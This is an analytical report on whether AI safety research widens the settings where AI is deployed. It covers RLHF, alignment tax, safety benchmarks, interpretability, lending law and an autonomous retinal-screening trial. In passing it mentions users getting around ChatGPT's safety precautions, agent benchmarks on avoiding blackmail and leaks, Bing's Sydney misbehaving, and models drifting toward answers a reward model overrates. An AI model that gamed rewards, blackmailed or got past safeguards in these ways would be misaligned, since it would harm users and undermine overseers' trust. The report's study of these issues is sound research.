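# Safety Research and the Settings in Which AI Can Be Deployed

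## The claim, its premises and the terms it uses

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some researchers and developers argue that it also makes AI more useful, because people will use a system in more places once they have good evidence that it is safe there. For example, an electricity company might use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to draft replies to customers, with an employee reading every draft before sending it. A bad draft takes up a minute or two of the employee's time. If the same model could open and close circuits on the company's power grid with nobody checking, a bad command could black out a city.

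The model may be equally capable in both jobs. It might pick the right grid command more often than it writes a flawless letter. *Capability* means what a system can do when people let it try, regardless of where they allow it to. The electricity company could therefore sensibly let the model write letters but not control the grid, without believing that it is any worse at the second task.

Official advice to infrastructure operators, which has no legal force, makes much the same distinction. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025 by the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) with seven partner agencies, covers the equipment that controls physical processes such as dams, water treatment and traffic signals. The agencies say that large language models typically belong in a company's business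 networks, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machinery. They say operators "almost certainly should not" use language models to make safety decisions about the machinery, because such models can produce plausible but false information. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of infrastructure where no human is in the loop.

A power plant can still use AI for some tasks, though. CISA and ASD's ACSC also describe a fictional case in which AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The risk they list is that staff replace equipment too early, which is a tolerable mistake. Decisions about where to deploy AI should therefore consider something narrower than a whole industry or site. A *deployment setting* is a particular combination of task, users, tools, surroundings and degree of autonomy in which an AI system operates. A system's *deployment set* is all the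 settings in which decision-makers allow it to operate.

Companies write down parts of these sets. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, customers may not automate high-stakes actions without human review in areas including critical infrastructure, medicine, credit and migration. OpenAI can grant exceptions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, and each exception covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. A *safeguard* is a measure that people add to a system or its surroundings to prevent or limit harm, such as a filter, a monitor or an access restriction. The permitted uses change over time. In February 2021 OpenAI clarified that it did not permit generators of tweets and Instagram posts, but the 2026 rules contain no such ban. OpenAI gives no reason in its changelog for dropping the ban, so the change is not evidence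 that safety research made this use permissible.

A developer's permission is rarely the only one that matters. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a joint standard of three international standards bodies, has the term *approval authority* for whoever must approve a system, which may be the buyer, a government body or several parties at once. If the developer, the operator and the regulator each hold a veto, the deployment set contains only the settings that all three accept:

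D = D(developer) ∩ D(operator) ∩ D(regulator)

Evidence that convinces the developer alone then opens nothing.

### Assurance and justified confidence

The same standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adapted that definition for security and privacy. In this report, *assurance* means the work of producing those grounds, in the form of evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated setting.

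"Claim" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech. ISO/IEC/IEEE define a claim as a true-or-false statement that a property stays within set limits, with a set degree of uncertainty, for a set time and under stated conditions. "This model is safe" does not meet this definition. A much closer example, which someone could check, is "For the next year, on this grid and with these operators on shift, the model will issue a harmful command less than once in 100,000."

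*Justified confidence* is confidence in a system's safety in a given setting that is no stronger than the evidence for that setting supports. The setting matters because evidence gathered in it may no longer apply once it changes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on mathematical safety guarantees, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver having to step in. According to the paper, one can conclude that the vehicle probably fails less than once in a million miles in the same domain. That conclusion might fail if human drivers got used to such cars and started driving more aggressively around them, even if the cars themselves stayed the same.

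Engineers often make a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The general term is "assurance case", which NIST's glossary defines as including the explicit assumptions on which the argument rests. ISO/IEC/IEEE ask for an argument that is both convincing and sound. Soundness requires valid reasoning and true premises, so an argument that convinces a regulator can still be unsound if one of its premises is false.

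### The argument in numbered premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Some settings remain closed to AI because nobody can be confident that failures there are rare enough.
2. Safety research can supply evidence that justifies such confidence.
3. Those who decide open a setting when the evidence arrives, and not before.

Therefore safety research widens the deployment set.

People who make this argument usually want to recommend safety research, and for that they need a further claim about value:

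4. The widening does more good than harm.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, supports the claim in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argues that AI stays out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour, and that research into how models work inside could help to set them. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a funding programme on a related hope. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI alignment, objects that such research can bring deployment forward before anyone has solved the more serious problems. Another objection is that it can make unsafe systems seem respectable.

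Dai's objection depends on a distinction between *legible* problems, which company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand, and *illegible* problems, which they cannot.

Each premise can fail separately. A setting might stay closed because of cost, law or the resistance of a profession, in which case premise 1 is false of that setting and safety evidence will not open it. Premise 2 is only that researchers can produce strong enough evidence. For the conclusion to follow, they must actually produce it, and for the settings that lack of confidence keeps closed, since a thorough study of AI in letter-writing does little to support its use in running the power grid.

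Premise 3 predicts that decision-makers act on good evidence when they get it, and that they wait for it. The second prediction, called the *halt assumption* here, is that decision-makers will hold back deployment while a safety problem they recognise remains unsolved. If they would have opened a setting even with the problem unsolved, safety research may still make the system's use there less harmful, but it has not widened the deployment set, so the argument does not apply to that setting. Dai's objection does not apply there either, because the research has not brought deployment forward.

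Premise 3 is a prediction about what people do, not a demand. Dalrymple and colleagues make a demand when they argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers *should* have to supply evidence adequate to justify high confidence in safety, and they point to the certification of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Some engineering history counts against the prediction, because people used bridges before engineers could make them reliably safe. By figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

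Someone can also accept premises 1 to 3 and reject premise 4. Dai, for example, grants that solving visible problems opens settings to AI deployment but argues that this is often bad. Another reason to doubt premise 4 is *risk compensation*, in which people take more risks because a measure has made an activity safer.

### The deployment rule

Premise 1 speaks of failures that are "rare enough", and one can put a number on that with ordinary expected-value arithmetic. Let B be the benefit per use, p the probability that a use ends in failure, and L the loss from a failure. The deployment rule is to use the system if

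B > p × L, which is the same as p < B / L.

Suppose each command the model gives to the grid brings 10 units of benefit and each failure does 1,000,000 units of harm. For the benefit to outweigh the harm, fewer than 1 in 100,000 commands can fail. If each customer letter also brings 10 units of benefit but a failure does only 100 units of harm, the failure rate only has to be below 1 in 10.

A model that fails once in 1,000 uses is easily acceptable for the letters, where the expected loss per use is 0.1 and the benefit is 10. On the grid, the expected loss is 1,000 for the same benefit, so the failure rate is 100 times too high. A model can therefore be equally capable in two settings but permitted in only one, even when everyone involved reasons well and agrees on the facts.

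Safeguards lower p, because p is the probability that a failure gets past them and does harm. They may also lower B, because checking takes time and restrictions reduce performance. The performance, time or money that people give up to make a system safer is usually called the *alignment tax*. If a human check on each grid command reduces the benefit from 10 units to 6, the failure rate with the check in place must be below 6 in 1,000,000. The check is worth having if it prevents more than 4 failures per million commands.

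The rule applies to one use at a time, so it doesn't account for *exposure*, the number of occasions on which a system could cause harm. If the model fails on the grid once in 200,000 commands, each command passes, because its expected loss is 5 and its benefit is 10. Over a million commands, we should still expect five failures that would not have happened without the model. Whether the gain is worth five blackouts is a question for premise 4, and the rule implies a yes only if B and L include everything that people care about.

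Operators often won't count losses that fall on others. An operator that bears a tenth of the losses from a blackout, with its customers bearing the rest, will put L at 100,000 and accept one failure in 10,000, which is ten times the rate acceptable for society as a whole. A single L is also a simplification, because real failures vary in size. One can multiply the probability of each kind of failure by its loss and add up the results, or set a separate limit for each kind. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a version of the second method called the societal risk curve, which sets how many adverse events of each magnitude a society will accept per year.

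### Being safe and seeming safe

Nobody observes p directly, so decision-makers apply the rule to an estimate of it. In this report, a system is safe for a setting if its true failure rate is below B / L, with all losses counted, and trusted if decision-makers believe it is safe. They can trust an unsafe system or fail to trust a safe one.

| | Trusted | Not trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | People use the system and gain from it | The system stays out and people lose the benefit |
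| Unsafe | People use the system and the expected harm exceeds the benefit | The system stays out, as it should |

Supporters of the argument worry most that people are missing out on safe AI systems because the evidence needed to trust them is missing. They think many such systems exist or soon will. Opponents worry that people will trust unsafe systems. Confidence in a system's safety that the evidence does not support is called *false assurance*, and it can arise without any dishonesty. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its public release. This is a fairly mild example, since getting past a chatbot's precautions is far less serious than causing a blackout, but it shows that long testing by capable people can miss problems that a crowd of users will find almost at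 once.

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a related concept, the *safety range*, meaning the most powerful AI systems that a given developer can develop and deploy safely. The safety range ranks systems by power, which includes both their abilities and the tools and access that people give them. It depends on what is actually safe, whereas the deployment set lists the settings that decision-makers allow for one system, safely or not. A developer could therefore widen a deployment set without extending its safety range, by persuading a regulator to allow more settings.

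Safety research can change a system's place in the table in several ways. Some of it makes an unsafe system safe, and some of it shows people that a safe system is safe. Carlsmith remarks that these two kinds of work overlap heavily, which is fair, because a researcher who finds out why a model fails has usually learned something about how to fix it. But research can also show that a system people already trust is unsafe. Red-teamers, who attack a system on purpose to find its faults, sometimes find behaviour bad enough for a developer to halt deployment. Good safety research of this kind shrinks the deployment set, so the conclusion that safety research widens the set can only be a claim about the balance of results over time.

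## Safety techniques that make the model itself more capable

Safety research can make AI more useful in two ways that people often confuse. If researchers train the electricity company's model to follow instructions better, the company benefits immediately in a job the model already does, because its letters to customers need fewer corrections. If researchers show that the model almost never issues a harmful grid command, the company may now let it work on the grid, even though the model's performance hasn't changed.

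Better letters are a *capability effect*, a change in what the model can do wherever people use it, while access to the grid is a *deployment effect*, a change in where people allow the model to work. Only the deployment effect bears on the claim that safety research widens the deployment set. A more capable model may also be allowed into new settings, since a larger benefit B makes the deployment rule easier to satisfy. But making the model bigger might achieve the same thing, so that would be an argument for AI research in general.

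Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is the best example of a safety technique that also makes the model much more capable.

### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in internet text, which doesn't teach it to do what users ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a hand-picked example in which someone asks OpenAI's GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog, and GPT-3 replies with more requests for stories.

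Ouyang and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. The team used such rankings, for 33,000 prompts, to train a separate *reward model* that predicts which answers people will prefer.
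3. The tuned GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted GPT-3 to earn higher scores.

The reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). For a pair in which a contractor preferred y₁ to y₂, its training minimises

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The difference between the scores is therefore the log-odds that a contractor prefers y₁. If y₁ scores 1 point higher, the probability that the contractor prefers it is 73%. If it scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88%.

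In the last step the model doesn't maximise r alone, because it might then drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. It maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability the model now gives the answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave after the imitation step. A larger β penalises drift more heavily.

The score in this formula reflects whatever the contractors prefer, without separating safety from usefulness. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted during training, the team put helpfulness to the user first.

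### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, which suggests that part of the gain came from bringing out abilities GPT-3 already had. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had done more for helpfulness than a hundredfold increase in size.

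The safety results were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but had no such advantage without that request, and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. It followed harmful instructions in most cases. The clearest gain was therefore in capability, on the kind of prompts that OpenAI's customers were already sending.

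RLHF also lowered the model's scores on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), a test of common-sense sentence completion (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, and worried that a high tax would stop people from adopting a technique. They reversed most of the losses by mixing in updates that rewarded the model for predicting its original training text. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD. Raising β instead worked less well and never fully restored the reading scores.

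Developers have since changed the method but kept the idea. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's answers won about 61% of comparisons and PPO's 57%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, also learn from rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a sum is right. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way and then added a further round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

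### The dispute over RLHF's side effects

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe consider it harmful that RLHF makes models more useful, because this draws more money and effort into building powerful ones. Paul Christiano, who helped lead the RLHF work at OpenAI, defends it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argues that researchers will struggle to make progress on harder alignment problems until they have put basic solutions into practice, and that more ambitious proposals also need models that learn from costly human judgements.

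He thinks the side effects were small. He says that imitation alone works nearly as well, that other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and that safety researchers account for little of total AI progress. He adds that avoiding RLHF would have created an *overhang*, in which people underestimate AI's abilities for longer and progress then arrives more abruptly.

The comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* turned into an argument about the effects of ChatGPT, which had come out two months earlier. One critic guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, but thought this money would speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities,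 perhaps three to five times as much as other AI investment. Christiano guessed that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. These are all guesses, and Christiano said he hadn't thought much about his.

Part of this argument is about deployment rather than capability. The critic said that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been controlling what they said, for instance on controversial subjects, and that RLHF made this much easier. The main evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which the critic said behaved so badly that it was economically unviable. Developers had apparently trained Sydney without RLHF, though this was an outsider's guess. If the guess is right, RLHF may have made chatbots fit for the public, but the lack of it did not stop Microsoft from releasing Sydney to the public.

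Another commenter pointed out that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it did little good either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. On this view, both the benefits and the harms of his work come from having RLHF earlier, so judging the work requires comparing their sizes.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a reply published by April 2023, rejects the defence. It argues that few people were working at the frontier before ChatGPT, so nobody should assume that someone else was about to have an obvious idea. It also argues that a small push early on an exponential curve has large consequences later, and can bring a lethal AGI much closer.

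A commenter objected that the mathematics doesn't support this. Suppose capability C grows exponentially, so that dC/dt = kC. A discovery that raises C by 1% makes every later level of capability arrive earlier by

ln(1.01) / k.

If capability doubles every year, a 1% push brings AGI forward by about five days, whether the discovery comes early or late. The authors replied that $2 billion of investment growing at 20% a year becomes far more than $2 billion after ten years. That is true, but it describes the gap in dollars, not the date AGI arrives. Early pushes would matter more if the growth rate rose with capability. With dC/dt = kC², for example, a 1% push removes about 1% of the time left before capability becomes infinite, so an earlier push saves more time.

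The reply's more convincing point is that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses their own. Neither side measured how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, so the dispute doesn't settle whether RLHF did more good than harm.

### Measuring safety relative to capability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) propose that researchers measure how much a technique improves both a safety score and general capability, using a proxy for capability such as image classification accuracy. They call any rise in capability a *capabilities externality*. Greater capability can help or harm safety, so such a rise makes the technique's overall effect less clear. They want safety research to improve safety more than ordinary progress would have.

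One way to write this is as

differential gain = ΔS − s × ΔC,

where ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔC the change in capability, and s the amount by which the safety score usually rises with each point of capability. Suppose s is 2, and a new technique adds 5 points of safety and 3 points of capability. Ordinary progress of 3 points would have added 6 points of safety, so the technique has a differential gain of −1.

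Hendrycks and Mazeika give training on users' preferences as an example of safety work that predictably makes models more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Their example of a better target is anomaly detection, or detecting inputs unlike those the model was trained on. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without raising accuracy much.

However, the test does not measure the effect on deployment. A technique that raises the safety score and leaves capability unchanged passes the test, even though it could allow AI to be deployed in new settings. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention the objection that safety work will create a false perception of safety and bring deployment forward, but they answer only that the field should be on guard against this.

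### What safety benchmarks measure

A safety score is useful here only if it measures something other than capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether many common safety benchmarks do this. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put the benchmarks on the same scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 results on which the models differed most. This combination accounts for about 71% of the variation in the results, and each model's value on it is its capability score.

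Next they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed, so the most capable model is the least safe.

| Benchmark | Intended target | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Overseeing models on long texts | 88.8% |
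| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

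For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low, and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track capability. This is less surprising for benchmarks like QuALITY, a reading comprehension test that researchers have used in experiments on supervising AI.

If scores on a safety benchmark correlate highly with general capability, a developer could raise them just by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. InstructGPT's better results on TruthfulQA, for instance, are weak evidence that it became safer rather than just more capable. But the improvement may still be real. If more capable models invent fewer facts, their failure rate p is lower in settings where invented facts cause the harm,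 and people may reasonably use them in more places.

Comparing models also doesn't show how a given technique affects any one of them. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score has a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error has only a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare calibration techniques on one model. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a meaningless test would have one too.

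In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) did a similar study of AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting attempts to get round a model's safety training. When they added more models, the last two figures moved to −0.16 and +0.34. Wang and colleagues describe their analyses as exploratory, and one of their correlations fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty. The figures around 30% in Ren and colleagues' study are also uncertain, because chance often produces correlations of that size among 26 models, but it is much less likely to produce the figures around 80%.

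A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that Wang and colleagues used, counts a model as safe if it tries to do harm and fails. This may partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first.

Capability alone doesn't make a model safe. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), two Phi-4 models with strong reasoning did much worse on safety tasks than models with dedicated safety training.

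### Recent measurements of the alignment tax

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as J₀ − J if a model's reasoning performance falls from J₀ to J after safety training, and as zero otherwise.

To measure the trade-off between safety and reasoning ability, Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, for five rounds on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal contains short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning. The researchers then measured the model's average accuracy on three reasoning tests and the share of 1,000 harmful questions it answered harmfully.

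| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points. This left the model worse at reasoning than it was before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers.

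To apply the deployment rule to this trade, suppose a correct answer is worth 1 unit and one question in 100 is harmful. Without safety training, the reasoning model is worth using only if a harmful answer does less than about 105 units of damage (0.634 / 0.00604). DirectRefusal raises that limit to about 4,060 units. The technique could therefore open settings in which harmful answers do a lot of damage, even though it makes the model much worse at its work. But if a harmful answer does less than about 52 units of damage, people are better off with the untreated model.

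The size of the tax depends heavily on the method. Training on SafeChain lowered the score of another model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by only 1 point on a test of graduate-level science, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples. It also improved safety less. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) follows up the same idea by rewriting safety examples to resemble the target model's own writing. It reports average reasoning accuracy 30.2% higher than with ordinary training on DirectRefusal, with safety maintained.

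Surveys disagree about whether the tax is inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as inevitable and notes that the fixes tried so far still leave a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats it as varying with training and testing methods, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. The later view fits the evidence better, since the same dataset lowered one model's score on the science test by 7 points and another's by only 1.

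### Classifying four techniques

One can classify a technique by asking two questions. First, does it change how well the model does a job it already has? Second, if performance stayed the same, would the technique give decision-makers a reason to allow AI in a setting now closed to it?

| Technique | Capability effect | Deployment effect |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Large gain in following instructions, with losses on some tests | Possible where it makes harmful failures rarer |
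| Output filter | None on the model, but users may lose some good answers | Possible where the blocked outputs were the obstacle |
| Interpretability | None directly, though findings may help to improve models | Can open a setting or close one |
| Formal verification | None directly, and the system may have to be simpler | The main purpose |

RLHF makes models more capable and also widens the settings in which they can be deployed, but the evidence for the first effect is much stronger. Raters directly compared InstructGPT's answers with GPT-3's, whereas nobody has shown that a company kept a chatbot off the market until RLHF was ready.

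An output filter blocks harmful answers before they reach the user, but does not change the model's abilities. It still has an alignment tax if it also blocks harmless answers.

Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, is harder to classify. Studying a model this way doesn't change its answers, so the evidence Amodei hopes for would have only a deployment effect. But researchers who learn how a model reasons may also learn how to improve its reasoning, which would be a capability effect. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because it lacked established benchmarks, so there is no figure for how closely progress in the field tracks capability.

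Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, is the purest case of a deployment effect. A proof about a grid controller doesn't make it better at controlling the grid, so the operator gains almost no usefulness unless someone allows the controller to be used in a new setting because of the proof.

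## Whether lack of confidence is what keeps AI out

Amodei's April 2025 essay contains the fullest statement of premise 1, that lack of confidence keeps AI out of some settings. Developers train models instead of programming each behaviour, so nobody can say exactly why a model makes a particular choice. Testers can find failures, but they can't rule out ones they haven't found. Amodei says people don't use such systems where a few mistakes could do great damage. He hopes interpretability will let researchers set bounds on possible errors before they happen.

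Amodei says opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes finance and safety-critical work, but he doesn't name a buyer who turned a model down for that reason. He also has a commercial interest in the claim, since he says openly that Anthropic plans to sell interpretability as an advantage in industries that highly value explanations.

A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, makes the same case to the US government. It recommends that federal agencies fund interpretability research and prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work. Its main support for premise 1 is a warning from the National Security Commission on AI, a body that advised Congress. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the commission predicted that leaders would not adopt AI systems and Congress would not fund them if the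 systems routinely failed or behaved unpredictably.

### What the law on mortgages requires

Amodei's most specific example is mortgage lending, where he says opacity is a legal barrier because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. That law is the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. A lender that refuses credit, or worsens the terms of an existing account, must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them how to get these. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

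The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that leaves it unable to give accurate reasons for its decisions. It also said that a lender cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry on *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). But the circular only interpreted an existing Act and regulation, and withdrawing it did not change either.

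Under CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the regulation, a lender has to name the factors that counted but not explain how or why they counted, so the duty is narrower than the word "explainable" suggests. The lender may write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. One acceptable way to pick the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just qualified. Suppose those people average 30 points for income, 25 for existing debts and 20 for length of residence, and a rejected applicant scores 28, 10 and 15. The shortfalls are 2, 15 and 5, so the lender would list debts first and length of residence second.

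With a scorecard, a lender can easily see which inputs mattered most, because the total is the sum of the parts. A large neural network has no such parts to compare, so lenders can use a second method to estimate which inputs mattered most. The CFPB pointed out that these explanations are approximations. The lender still has to check that they are accurate, which may be impossible with an opaque model.

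Interpretability research could therefore help lenders comply with the law if it gave them a reliable ranking of the factors behind each refusal. The ranking wouldn't have to explain the model's whole mechanism, but it would have to include every principal reason, because the CFPB commentary forbids lenders to omit any. This is a problem for the methods that Amodei describes. His company found over 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. A lender that can read only a small fraction of them can't rule out a principal reason among the rest.

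A lender also cannot easily avoid the rule by letting an opaque model approve the good applications and sending the others to an employee. Under the commentary, if an automated score neither approves nor rejects an application and a person then refuses it, the reasons given must come from both the score and the person's assessment.

The mortgage example fits premise 1 badly, though. A lender whose model had never made a bad loan or treated anyone unfairly would still break the law if it couldn't say why the model turned people down. A lender can also give accurate reasons for a foolish decision. The duty to explain decisions to applicants, rather than doubt about safety, keeps opaque models out of this setting, and lenders can still use simpler ones.

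Elsewhere in banking, US regulators have not said what evidence would be good enough. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and two other agencies replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope as too new and fast-changing, and says banks will face no criticism for departing from the guidance. A bank that wants to use a language model for something important may well hold back because it doesn't know what its regulator will accept later. Researchers can do little about that without a stated standard for their evidence to meet.

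### A setting that evidence did open

Medicine provides a much better example for the argument. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Doctors can treat it well if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. A system called IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, analyzes photographs of the retina and determines whether the patient needs a specialist, without a doctor checking the result first.

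*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system with the kind of patients and staff it was meant for. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at 10 primary care sites. The clinics' existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, along with scans of the retina's thickness, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. Before the trial began, the developers froze the system and the team discussed the pass marks with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

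| Measure | Pass mark | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients the system flagged) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients it cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The team could analyse 819 patients, of whom 198 were diseased, meaning they had more than mild retinopathy. The system flagged 173 of the 198, including all 16 with the most advanced form. The Wisconsin centre had no complete grading for 40 patients, and if the system had been wrong about every one of them, sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7%. The confidence interval also reaches below the 85% pass mark, so the true sensitivity could be slightly lower than that. An almost identical system had reached 97% on a set of laboratory images. Someone relying on that result would have expected the system to miss 3% of cases, but in clinics it missed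 about 13%.

The FDA authorised the system in April 2018, the first time it had let an AI make a diagnosis on its own in any field of medicine. The authorisation covered adults aged 22 or older with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, which is close to the group in the trial. Premises 2 and 3 both held in this case, because researchers produced evidence for a particular setting and the regulator didn't allow the system to be used there until it had that evidence.

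The AI misses one case in eight, but many patients would otherwise have had no examination at all. Specialists miss cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists using a hand-held method caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Of 1,000 patients like those in the trial, about 240 have the disease. If only half of them ever see a specialist, at least 120 cases go unnoticed. If all 1,000 have the AI examination, it misses about 30 cases and sends about 70 healthy people to a specialist unnecessarily. This comparison slightly overstates the AI's benefit, because some of the 30 patients it misses may now skip an examination they would otherwise have had.

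The FDA allowed AI into this setting partly because of a trial that counted the system's errors. The system has some parts a doctor would recognise, such as separate detectors for tiny haemorrhages, but nobody had to explain every step of its reasoning. Counting errors works when failures are common enough to show up among a few hundred patients. It would not work for a grid controller that may fail only once in 100,000 commands, so Amodei's case for looking inside the model is stronger there.

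### What happened after approval

Clinics were slow to take up the system after 2018, which suggests that lack of confidence was not the only obstacle. Shah, Sokol and colleagues studied the records of almost 5 million Americans with diabetes, as Hutton (2024) reports for an ophthalmology news site. They found that about 0.09% of patients received an AI examination between 2021 and 2023, after it had its own billing code. Use hardly changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023. Over the same period, remote imaging without AI grew by 185%.

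These figures come from 62 healthcare organisations and are not a sample of the whole country. They also suggest less use than the manufacturer's report of over 1,000 clinics, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats. Both can be true, since a clinic may own the system but rarely use it.

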